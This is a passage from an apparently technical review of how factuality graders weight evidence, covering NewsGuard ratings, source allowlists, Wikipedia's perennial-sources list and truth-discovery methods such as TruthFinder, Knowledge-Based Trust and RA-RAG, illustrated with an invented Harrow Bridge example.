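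### The default for unrated sites

Because so many sites are unrated, the default weight a grader gives them can matter more than the ratings. Suppose a wider search on Harrow Bridge returns the same three travel sites, along with a local newspaper that gives the correct opening date, 1934. The newspaper has a NewsGuard score of 90, so its page gets a weight of 0.9. The travel sites are unrated, so each gets the default weight, *d*. The claim that Edith Marsh designed the bridge rests on one page from an engineering society, which is also unrated because it isn't a news site.

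The grader can mark a claim as supported if the supporting pages outweigh the contradicting ones and have a total weight of at least 0.4. The second condition stops a single very weak page from settling a claim.

| Default weight *d* | "Opened in 1931" (false): weight for and against | Verdict | "Edith Marsh designed it" (true): weight for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 and 0.9 | Supported (wrong) | 1.0 | Supported (right) |
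| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.9 | Supported (wrong) | 0.5 | Supported (right) |
| 0.35 | 1.05 and 0.9 | Supported (wrong) | 0.35 | Unsupported (wrong) |
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.9 | Unsupported (right) | 0.2 | Unsupported (wrong) |
| 0 | 0 and 0.9 | Unsupported (right) | 0 | Unsupported (wrong) |

Every row uses the same newspaper with the same rating. Rejecting the false date requires a default of 0.3 or less, but accepting the true claim about the designer requires at least 0.4, so no single default gets both right. With a default of zero, the rating database in effect becomes an allowlist, because unrated sites carry no weight.

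Separate defaults for different kinds of site can resolve this. With a default of 0.8 for professional bodies, universities and public agencies and 0.2 for anonymous commercial sites, the grader would judge both claims correctly. These numbers were chosen to fit the example; in a real system, the developer should set them by checking how often unrated pages of each kind are right on claims with known answers.

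The average score of rated sites is not a reliable default for unrated ones, because raters do not choose sites at random. They look first at popular outlets and notorious ones. A site's absence from a list of bad sites does not mean that it is good, either. When Lin and colleagues turned the Iffy index into scores, they gave 0 to every site on it and 1 to every other site. Whatdoesitmean.com was not on the list and so got a 1, although the fact-checkers had given it 0.

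### What the ratings favour

Any weighting scheme built on these ratings favours news over other kinds of source. For many claims, the best evidence is a museum's catalogue, a court record or a manufacturer's manual, and none of these has a corrections column or a policy on separating news from opinion. If unrated sources get a low default weight, a newspaper's summary of a court ruling could outweigh the ruling itself.

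The usefulness of ratings also depends on language and country. Rönnback and colleagues collected results in eight European countries but could analyse only three, because NewsGuard had no ratings for sites in Dutch, Polish, Slovak, Czech or Hungarian. Media Bias/Fact Check says its method is still tailored mainly to American politics. Conditions outside an outlet's control can also lower its score. NewsGuard acknowledges that a highly professional site will get 95 instead of 100 if it withholds its journalists' names for their safety, and Media Bias/Fact Check lowers the credibility rating of outlets that work under censorship.

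New sites start at a disadvantage. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) note in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* that these sites have no reputation to assess, which is one reason researchers train models to predict ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating adds to the disadvantage by giving up to 3 of its 10 points for traffic and age. NewsGuard is more lenient, at least on corrections. A site less than a year old can pass that criterion without having published any corrections if the review finds no clear falsehood to correct.

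A more basic problem is that a site's rating is an average, while a grader uses one page. Lin and colleagues accept this as a limitation of all domain ratings, since good outlets make mistakes and poor ones often reprint sound reports from news agencies. The problem is worse for a grader than for a researcher who studies millions of links, because errors in individual cases don't average out within a single verdict. The search also selects pages by their content. Suppose 98% of the dates on a travel site are correct. If the grader searches for the false claim "Harrow Bridge opened in 1931", the page most likely to match is one that contains that mistake, so the site's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of that page.

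### The dispute over political bias

Right-leaning sites get lower NewsGuard scores on average, and their defenders attribute this to bias. InfluenceWatch records complaints from right-of-centre critics that the company favours traditional newspapers and marks down conservative outlets. Newsmax is a television network friendly to President Trump, and its website scored 20. Its spokesman told WTOP News, in *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), that NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill started the company to deprive conservative media of advertising. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that, for example, there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections.

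The gap in scores between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets is large. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) examined links that well-connected users shared on X around the 2024 US election. The middle half of the scores ran from 87.5 to 100 for links to left-leaning outlets and from 20 to 69.5 for links to right-leaning ones. These figures count an outlet each time someone links to it, so a few popular sites can dominate them. However, Rönnback and colleagues also found lower scores for right-leaning sites across NewsGuard's whole database.

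A gap in scores between conservative and liberal outlets does not by itself show whether the raters are biased or the lower-rated outlets are less reliable. Individual scores do not consistently favor liberal outlets. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* lists the conservative *National Review* at 92.5 and CNN at 80, and Fox News at 69.5 and the liberal MS NOW at 49.5. A study described in the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* attributes low scores among small partisan sites to missing editorial practices and poor transparency. Jana Lasser worked on both this study and the composite of six rating sets, so the two are not entirely separate evidence.

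That explanation supports NewsGuard's claim to apply its rules evenly, but a grader that uses its ratings could still be politically biased. If small partisan sites lose points because they don't name their owners, the grader will discount their true statements along with their false ones. When such sites are more common on one side of politics, the grader will reject more true claims that only that side reports. A fairer test would compare how often statements are true on left- and right-leaning sites with the same score.

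The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, began investigating NewsGuard in May 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026), the company handed over more than 40,000 pages of documents. In February 2026, NewsGuard sued the FTC, accusing it of using its powers to censor speech it disagreed with. NewsGuard also accused the agency of holding up a $13 billion merger of two advertising groups until they agreed not to use its ratings. The FTC called the accusations "untethered from both law and fact".

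The agency withdrew its demand for documents on 17 April 2026, but the lawsuit continued. On 6 October a federal appeals court in Washington questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm that the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, as Perlman (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal appears to be undecided. The case gives developers a reason not to build a grader that depends on live access to one company's ratings. A dated copy, where the licence allows one, also lets them reproduce old verdicts after the scores change.

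## Restricting evidence to a list of approved sources

Giving unrated sites a weight of zero creates an allowlist by default, but many developers draw one up deliberately. They could instead use a blocklist of sites to exclude, but Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that a blocklist admits any bad site nobody has added yet. The drawback of an allowlist is that it excludes good sites nobody has approved yet, such as the engineering society's site, which correctly names Harrow Bridge's designer.

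The grader's code has to enforce the list, because asking a model to prefer approved sources changes little. Einarsson and colleagues asked their Icelandic service's model the same 287 questions with and without a list of trusted domains in its instructions. The list raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%.

### A single encyclopedia

The simplest allowlist has one entry, as in FActScore, which accepts only Wikipedia. Volunteer editors decide what Wikipedia contains and can change an article at any time. Graders often search a saved copy, though, so a correction has no effect until the developer loads a newer one. If Wikipedia does not settle a claim, FActScore counts it as unsupported, as it does a false claim.

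A 2024 experiment suggested that using such a narrow list might change the results very little. To save money, Huang and Chen replaced Google in SAFE's procedure with a search of a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The number of claims marked as supported had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number marked as unsupported had one of 0.82. They concluded that the change had very little impact.

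The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare totals, not verdicts on individual claims. If the Wikipedia version had rejected ten more true claims in every answer, both correlations would have been the same. The lower correlation, 0.82 for unsupported claims, matters more here because the Wikipedia version counts a claim as unsupported when Wikipedia doesn't cover it. The square of 0.82 is 0.67, so the Wikipedia version's counts don't account for about a third of the variation in SAFE's unsupported counts.

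The result is still plausible for the questions they used, which asked about specific subjects from 38 broad topics. Such subjects usually have a Wikipedia article, and many of the pages that Google returns repeat the same well-known facts, so the two searches find much the same information. They would not do so for questions about a small company's products, repairs to a local bridge or anything that happened after December 2021.

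Results on other claims vary widely. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) compared collections of evidence on six sets of claims. Average accuracy was 37% with the introductions of Wikipedia articles and 47% with Google. Wikipedia was slightly ahead on one set (74% to 72%) and far behind on another (1% to 26%). Choosing a collection automatically for each set raised the average to 51%.

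Benchmarks can hide this problem. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) note in *Ev²R* that several popular benchmarks take their claims from Wikipedia and accept only Wikipedia pages as evidence. A grader limited to Wikipedia has an advantage on such a test, while one that finds the answer in government statistics may get no credit for its evidence.

### Official and scientific sources

A broader allowlist can rely on institutions that already vet their members. Niwa and colleagues compiled such a list for JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They began with web addresses that Japan's domain registry issues only to verified organisations, such as government bodies, universities and companies, and with the 73 members of the national newspaper association. Because annotators in a pilot needed sources outside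 these groups, the researchers added the sites of companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on politics, disasters and similar subjects. The finished list has 1,397 domains.

The registry, the newspaper association, the stock exchange and Wikipedia's editors decide which sources get on the list, and the developer decides which of these institutions to trust. The list stays the same until the developer compiles it again. Not all of these institutions check for accuracy. A registry confirms only that a company exists, so a travel firm with a verified address would get on the list whether or not its web pages were true.

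Annotators labelled 29.2% of the claims "not enough information" because the approved pages did not settle them, even though the search had found an average of 9.4 approved pages per claim and had found none for only two claims. The number of approved pages a search returns is therefore a poor measure of coverage. Some of the claims with this label might have been checkable on other sites, or in the PDF documents that the researchers left out to save annotators' time, but the researchers did not report how many.

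For medical claims, a developer might approve only scientific literature. Vladika and Matthes (2024) tested this in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, using the same pipeline to search Wikipedia and 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. When the pipeline searched by meaning rather than keywords, PubMed scored slightly higher on two sets of specialist claims, with F1 scores of 76.8 and 74.5 against Wikipedia's 75.4 and 73.2. Wikipedia scored higher on everyday health questions (76.5 to 72.0) and on health claims from Twitter (82.5 to 76.2). The test excluded every claim labelled as lacking enough evidence, and the pipeline had to answer "supported" or "refuted", so these scores do not show how it would handle a claim that neither source covers.

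One of their examples shows how a reputable database can mislead. The pipeline checked the false claim that taking vitamin C regularly prevents colds. PubMed returned a 2013 abstract suggesting that people who already have a cold might try vitamin C, and the pipeline marked the claim as supported. Wikipedia's article cited a systematic review, which pools the results of many trials, and led to the right verdict. An allowlist that admits all of PubMed gives an old or marginal study the same standing as the best review, so the grader still has to consider the date and type of each study.

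Developers can also combine collections, because any one collection may lack the evidence for or against a claim. The system in *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google, removes duplicates and ranks the remaining sentences together. Including Google widens coverage, but it also lets in evidence from sources that nobody has approved.

### A database of past fact-checks

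Professional fact-checkers have already investigated many political claims, and a grader can search their articles. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, chooses which claims to check and adds to its archive as it publishes. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (November 2025), DeVerna, Yang, Yan and Menczer tested how much such an archive helps.

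They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to judge 6,137 claims on PolitiFact's six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Each model first used its own knowledge or, if it had web search, what it found online. It then judged the claims again with the most similar summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. The table shows macro F1, which counts each of the six verdicts equally, for some of the models. The curated runs in the table used six summaries per claim.

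| Model | No retrieval | Web search | Curated summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
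| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

Across all models, scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.38 with no retrieval and from 0.25 to 0.76 with web search. The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%, with gains from 21% to 351%. Most of these percentages are large because the starting scores were low. The gains were 21% and 42% for the two OpenAI models that could already search the web effectively. The Gemini models scored slightly worse with web search than without it and almost never cited a page.

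The main limitation is that every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so models could copy the label. The database included an article on every claim in the test, and the search placed the right one among the top six for 98% of claims. The 233% gain is an upper bound on what curation can add, and it applies only to claims that PolitiFact has already checked. The experiment did not remove the verdicts and the matching articles, which would be necessary to estimate the benefit for new claims. The web-search scores have a similar problem. Even without the summaries, the OpenAI search models linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 44% to 46% of their answers.

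The models had instructions to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. But in the few cases where the search missed the right article, they often gave a verdict anyway. A grader for new claims would lack the right article much more often.

DeVerna and colleagues also examined the political lean of the sites that the OpenAI search models cited, measured by whether Democrats or Republicans shared each site on Twitter. The citations leaned left, whether or not PolitiFact's own pages were counted. This measure describes a site's audience, not the accuracy or slant of the cited page. The data cannot show whether the lean comes from the models, their search tools or a real difference in reliability between the sites that each side shares.

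### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Wikipedia's editors summarise their years of arguments about which publications to trust in a public list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. A publication usually gets an entry after at least two significant discussions or one formal request for comment. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should almost never cite a deprecated source. According to Wikipedia's instructions for the list, anyone may update it to reflect a discussion, but deprecating a source requires a formal request for comment across the whole project. If nobody has discussed a source on the editors' noticeboard for four calendar years, its entry usually gets a mark to show that opinion may have changed.

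Many ratings on the list depend on the subject or the kind of page, so a grader should not approve every source rated "generally reliable". In the July 2022 version, editors had no consensus on whether Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency was reliable for general news, but considered it generally unreliable on international politics. They accepted Amazon as a source for a book's release date but rejected its customer reviews. Other ratings depend on when an article was published. Editors consider the technology site CNET reliable before October 2020 but unreliable since November 2022, when it began using AI to write articles. A grader that uses these ratings needs to store the subject, page type and dates along with the domain.

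A source's absence from the list doesn't show whether it is reliable. According to the page, the source may be so good that nobody questioned it, or so poor that nobody bothered to discuss it. A Wikipedia editor can assess such a source personally, but a grader with a strict allowlist drops it. Niwa and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting the domains that Wikipedia articles cite, which picks up respected sources that have never been disputed.

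### What a narrower list costs

An invented example shows the trade-off between coverage and precision. Suppose a grader checks 100 true claims and 20 false ones. With evidence from the open web, it marks 92 true claims and 8 false ones as supported. With evidence only from an allowlist, it marks 70 true claims and 2 false ones as supported. In both cases, it marks the rest as unsupported.

| | Open web | Allowlist |
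|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of supported claims that are true | 92/100 = 92% | 70/72 = 97% |
| Recall: share of true claims marked as supported | 92/100 = 92% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Correct verdicts | 104/120 = 87% | 88/120 = 73% |
| Score: share of all claims marked as supported | 100/120 = 83% | 72/120 = 60% |

The allowlist prevents 6 false supports but causes 22 false rejections. The answer's correct score is 83%, since 100 of its 120 claims are true. The open-web grader gives exactly this score because its errors cancel out, while the grader restricted to the allowlist gives a much lower one.

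Much of this damage comes from giving the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it does not address. Suppose the approved pages contradict 14 of the false claims and, through an error, one true claim, and leave 33 claims undecided, 29 true and 4 false. If the grader labels these 33 "not covered", it gives a verdict on the other 87 claims and is right on 84 of them (97%). It labels 72 of the 87 as supported, for a score of 83%, which is close to the correct figure.

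The label also prevents the mistake of treating uncovered claims as false. In this example, 29 of the 33 uncovered claims are true (88%), a slightly higher share than among all the claims. Lack of coverage is evidence against a claim only if the list covers true claims more often than false ones, which a developer can check on claims with known answers.

A grader can also use the label to decide when to search more widely. Suppose it searches the open web for the 33 uncovered claims and finds support for 24 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. In total, it has now marked 94 true claims and 4 false ones as supported, with a precision of 96% and a recall of 94%. The BAFE grader similarly tries Wikipedia before Google. The grader should still report which verdicts rest on unapproved pages and how many claims remain uncovered. Otherwise, an answer full of uncheckable statements could earn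 a high score from the few claims the list covers.

Einarsson and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in the Icelandic service, although it answers questions rather than grading claims. They compared web search with a collection of about 670 articles by experts on the European Union. Reviewers found that the system answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations with web search but only 48.5% with the curated articles. When it answered, they judged 85% of the web answers and 89% of the curated ones factually accurate, too small a difference to rule out chance. The two sets of answers covered different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little sign that the curated collection made answers much more accurate.

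When the curated articles did not contain enough information, the system usually told the user so. That is much better than what DeVerna and colleagues saw when their search missed the right article, so a developer should test how well the chosen model recognises claims that the list does not cover.

### Which true claims an allowlist rejects

An allowlist is much more likely to leave out some kinds of true claims than others. If the omissions were random, a developer could correct the total score for them.

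Recent facts are the most obvious gap. The experts wrote the Icelandic articles between 2011 and 2013, so the collection had little on the 2026 referendum campaign. It left 59% of questions about the debate's competing positions unanswered, compared with a few per cent for web search. A database of fact-checks also lags behind events, because someone must notice a claim, investigate it and publish a fact-check before the grader can use it.

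Approved lists also cover local facts and facts recorded in other languages poorly. Vladika and Matthes removed papers in languages other than English from their copy of PubMed. English Wikipedia's source ratings do not apply to its other language editions, and Persian Wikipedia, for instance, relies heavily on Iranian state media. A locally compiled list can help, as the Japanese one does, but "official" status is a poor standard where the government controls the press and the statistics. A general search may also miss good local sources. The Icelandic system never cited the country's public broadcaster in its 287 web answers, although a later run with almost the same setup cited it 50 times. Searching the approved sites directly is therefore safer than filtering the results of a general search.

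New or unpopular findings can be true long before an approved source accepts them. Wikipedia's list rates the main preprint repository for physics and computer science as generally unreliable, except for papers by established experts. A grader restricted to approved sources on this list would miss a correct result by an unknown researcher until a journal published it. The list also advises editors that failing to find a better source than an unreliable one "may suggest that the information is inaccurate". That is sensible advice for encyclopedia editors, who can wait, but a grader that follows it will penalise a model for reporting a true discovery early.

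An allowlist can also hide errors that approved sources share. Suppose a county website, an encyclopedia and a national newspaper all take the wrong length for Harrow Bridge from the same old guidebook, while a local historian has measured the bridge and published the correct figure on a blog. An open search would at least show the grader a disagreement. The allowlist excludes the blog, so the grader sees only agreement. A benchmark whose annotators see only approved pages, such as JSFactCheckBench, would miss the error too. To find such errors, an auditor needs some claims whose answers come from evidence outside the list, such as original records or direct measurements.

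## Estimating reliability from how often sources agree

Published ratings and allowlists cover only sources that somebody has already assessed. Truth discovery tries to do without such assessments, using only the pattern of agreement among sources. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe it as combining conflicting information from many sources while estimating how reliable each source is. A source that usually gives the same answers as others gets a high credibility score, and its answers then count for more when sources disagree.

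The program needs reliable sources to find the true answers and true answers to find the reliable sources, so it estimates both in repeated rounds. It starts by giving every source equal weight and picking the most likely answer to each question. It then scores each source by how often it gave those answers, and votes again using the scores as weights, repeating until the scores stop changing. The method depends on each question usually having one right answer and many wrong ones, so that sources that are right agree with each other, while sources that make separate mistakes tend to give different answers.

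### TruthFinder and the arithmetic of agreement

Yin, Han and Yu introduced an early and influential version, TruthFinder, in 2007. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) restates its formulas. A source's trustworthiness, T, is the average confidence of the answers it gives. If several sources give the same answer, TruthFinder takes the probability that the answer is wrong to be the product of their values of (1 − T), so

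confidence = 1 − (1 − T₁)(1 − T₂)(1 − T₃)…

Suppose each of the three travel sites that date Harrow Bridge to 1931 has a trustworthiness of 0.8. The confidence in 1931 is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. A newspaper with a trustworthiness of 0.9 gives 1934, so the confidence in 1934 is 90%. Both confidences are high, even though the bridge cannot have opened in both years, because the formula ignores sources that give a different answer. TruthFinder includes a damping factor to allow for sources that depend on each other, but applies the same factor to every source.

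*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) replaced this with a calculation in which the probabilities of competing answers add up to 1. Each source that supports an answer multiplies that answer's relative weight by nA/(1 − A), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of equally likely wrong answers. This is a form of log-odds weighting. With an accuracy of 0.6 and ten wrong answers, the factor is 15. If four such sources give one answer and two give another, the relative weights are 15⁴ and 15², and the first answer has a probability of 99.5%. Sources that are right only 60% of the time can produce near certainty because four independent sources would rarely pick the same wrong answer out of ten.

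### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers applied the idea to a large part of the web. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from more than 2 billion pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They aimed to score pages by how accurate their contents were instead of how popular the pages were.

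Errors by the extraction programs were far more common than errors on the pages. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read these pages and between them report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A model that treated every report as a separate source would count equal support for both answers and attribute some of the programs' errors to the pages.

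The researchers therefore estimated the two kinds of error separately. Their model first estimates how likely each page is to contain a fact, given which programs found it there and how reliable those programs are. It then estimates whether the fact is true. A page's accuracy is the average probability that its facts are true, with less weight on facts that the page may not contain. Finally, the model updates its estimate of each program's quality and repeats these steps. A factuality grader similarly needs to separate its own errors from the page's, so that an accurate page does not lose credit when the grader misreads it, as SAFE did with the *City of God* nominations.

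The model could score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites because it found at least five correctly extracted facts on each. To test its judgments of individual facts, the researchers compared them with Freebase, a public database. They labelled a fact true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase gave a different value. They also rejected impossible values, such as an athlete weighing more than 1,000 pounds. Separating the two kinds of error made the model's probabilities more accurate, but it did not improve the ranking of true facts above false ones. Using Freebase to set each source's starting accuracy did improve the ranking, raising its score from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Some of this gain may be circular, since the test labels also came from Freebase.

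The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen sites with scores above 0.9, reading ten facts from each. They judged 85 trustworthy and failed the other 15 for reasons other than false facts. Twelve had too many trivial facts, as when most of the facts from a Hindi film site said that a film was in Hindi, and the other three had off-topic facts or extraction errors. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, so the method found accurate sites that few others linked to. But each of the 100 sites had supplied hundreds of facts or more, so the check provides little evidence about sites near the minimum of five. The researchers also did not check a comparable sample of low-scoring sites, which would have shown how often the method marks down accurate ones.

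Google did not announce any use of the scores in search. A spokesperson told Communications of the ACM's *True or False?* that "this was research" and that the company had no specific plans to put it into products. Dong (2023), in *Generations of Knowledge Graphs*, reviews the wider effort to collect facts from the whole web. It had produced about 100 million facts with more than 90% confidence, when Freebase held 637 million and Google's own database 18 billion. The most effective method turned out to be importing data from well-curated sources, so the builders of these databases had in practice chosen something close to an allowlist. Dong adds that resolving conflicts between sources matters less when there are only a few authoritative ones.

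### RA-RAG

Language models have since made it much easier to compare what sources say, because a model can answer a question from ordinary text without a fixed format for facts. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use this in a system called RA-RAG. Retrieval-augmented generation means having a model answer from documents that a search has found. RA-RAG handles a question in four steps:

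1. It searches each source separately, and a language model answers from that source's top three documents alone. If they don't contain the answer, the model should reply "I don't know".
2. A second model scores how well the documents support each answer. RA-RAG replaces poorly supported answers with "I don't know".
3. A third model groups answers with the same meaning, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".
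4. Each source votes for its group with a weight, v, and the group with the highest total wins. This is a weighted majority vote.

RA-RAG sets the weights in advance by running these steps on a batch of questions with no known answers. Every weight starts at 1. After each round, it calculates for each source

w = answers that match the winner / questions the source answered

v = Nw − 1

where N is the number of sources and "I don't know" does not count as an answer. It then votes again with the new weights, and stops when they settle or after a set number of rounds.

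N stands in for the largest number of different answers that the sources could give. A source that guesses at random among N answers is right 1/N of the time and gets a weight of zero. The rescaling also widens the differences between sources. With five sources, one with w = 0.8 has a weight of 3 and outvotes two with w = 0.4, which have a weight of 1 each. Without rescaling, they would tie. A grader that asks yes-or-no questions should use 2 instead of N, because otherwise a source that answers by tossing a coin would have a positive weight.

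Once the weights are set, RA-RAG queries sources in order of reliability and stops when four have given an answer. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this reduced model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources, whether or not they had anything relevant, gave an accuracy of 68.9%.

The filter in the second step protects the reliability estimates as well as the answers. Given irrelevant documents, Llama 3 8B replied "I don't know" to only 51% of one set of trivia questions. For most of the rest, it gave an answer that the documents did not support. Filtering raised the share of "I don't know" replies to 91%. Without the filter, a source with few relevant documents would get credit or blame for what the model remembered or made up.

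### How well RA-RAG works

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources. For each question, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase a correct Wikipedia passage and write documents supporting nine different wrong answers. Each source had a 60% chance of covering a question, and its reliability set the chance that it then gave the right answer rather than one of the nine wrong ones. In the hardest test, reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones ("adversaries" in the paper) 10% of the time. The researchers estimated the weights on 200 questions and tested on 1,400 others. The table gives RA-RAG's accuracy with Llama 3 8B and nine sources on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

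| Method | 1 unreliable source | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Robust RAG, which assumes that most passages are right | 67.6% | 54.0% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| Equal-weight vote | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

Without any documents, the model scored 25.3%. When one of the nine sources was unreliable, estimating reliability scored no higher than an equal vote. When five were unreliable, it scored 11.5 points higher, the same gain that knowing the true reliabilities would have given. RA-RAG did well even with seven unreliable sources, which seems surprising for a method that relies on agreement.

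This result comes from how the simulated sources make mistakes. An adversary gives the right answer 10% of the time and each of nine wrong answers 10% of the time, so it is guessing at random among ten answers. The simulation draws each source's guesses separately, so two reliable sources will agree far more often than any two of these adversaries. The experiment did not include seven websites repeating one false story, which would be much harder to overcome.

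The test on real sources used two politicians' claims that PolitiFact had judged and posts from an X account that shares breaking news. GPT-4o-mini used 20 Google News results to decide whether each claim was true.

| Source | Claims | Share actually true | RA-RAG's estimate | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
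| Account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but Hwang and colleagues do not describe removing fact-checking articles from the search results. The model may have read PolitiFact's verdicts on the politicians' claims, as models did in DeVerna's experiment. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits news claims with plenty of fact-checks and would be harder to apply to specialised subjects.

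Hwang and colleagues also resampled the account's posts to vary the true share from 10% to 90%, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the estimated and actual shares. This is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any checker that accepts true posts more often than false ones will show a very high correlation. If a checker accepts a fraction a of true posts and b of false ones, and the true share is r, its estimate will average ra + (1 − r)b, which is a straight line in r.

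### Two rounds by hand

Suppose five sources answer five questions about Harrow Bridge. The correct answers, which the method is not given, are 1934, Marsh, 212 metres, five arches and Pell.

| Question | Newspaper | Engineering society | Travel site 1 | Travel site 2 | Walking guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year opened | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1931 | 1934 |
| Designer | Marsh | Marsh | Hale | Marsh | Marsh |
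| Length in metres | 212 | 212 | 220 | 205 | 212 |
| Number of arches | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Builder | Pell | No answer | Dunn | Dunn | Crane |

In the first round, every source has one vote. The winners are 1934, Marsh, 212, 5 and Dunn. The first four are right, but Dunn wins by two votes to one because both travel sites happen to make the same mistake. Comparing each source with the winners gives these scores:

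| | Newspaper | Engineering society | Travel site 1 | Travel site 2 | Walking guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in round 1 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Weight for round 2 (5w − 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matches in round 2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Weight for round 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the second round, Pell gets 3 points from the newspaper, Dunn gets 2 from the travel sites and Crane gets 2 from the walking guide. Pell wins, and the other four answers stay the same. The travel sites lose their credit for Dunn, so their weights fall to zero. A third round gives the same answers, and the method stops with all five correct. It was able to correct the majority's wrong answer because the travel sites made different mistakes on other questions, which showed that they were unreliable.

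### When sources share an error

Now suppose the two travel sites and the walking guide all take their facts from one old brochure, which is right about the designer and the number of arches but wrong about the other three facts.

| Question | Newspaper | Engineering society | Each of the three brochure sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year opened | 1934 | 1934 | 1931 |
| Designer | Marsh | Marsh | Marsh |
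| Length in metres | 212 | 212 | 220 |
| Number of arches | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Builder | Pell | No answer | Dunn |
| Matches in round 1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Weight for round 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

1931 wins the first round by three votes to two. It wins the second by 12 points to 2.5, and the weights no longer change. The method has settled on three wrong answers and gives each brochure site four times the weight of the newspaper, which was right about everything.

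Expressing the result as a probability makes it look even more certain. With the formula from *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a starting accuracy of 0.8 and ten possible wrong answers, the probability of 1931 is 97.5% after the first round and more than 99.9999% after the second. Further rounds add no evidence and only give more weight to the sources that said 1931, because the first round wrongly accepted that answer.

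In a similar example from Dong and colleagues, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong, and TruthFinder accepts every value from the copied source. Dong and colleagues propose to detect copying and give the copies less weight. The Google researchers could not apply such methods to billions of pages when they built Knowledge-Based Trust.

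Sources can also share errors without copying, as tests on language models show. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker dependence also reduces how much evidence agreement provides. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judging models, and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A grader that polls several judging models would be overconfident because their errors are correlated.

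Estimating reliability from agreement can work well when the sources are different enough. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models chosen to vary in size, family and subject. Weights estimated from agreement alone gave 76.9% accuracy, 2 points above the best single model and about the same as weights fitted to known answers. They also prove that agreement is enough to determine the reliabilities if at least three sources do better or worse than random guessing, the questions have three or more possible answers, and the sources err independently.

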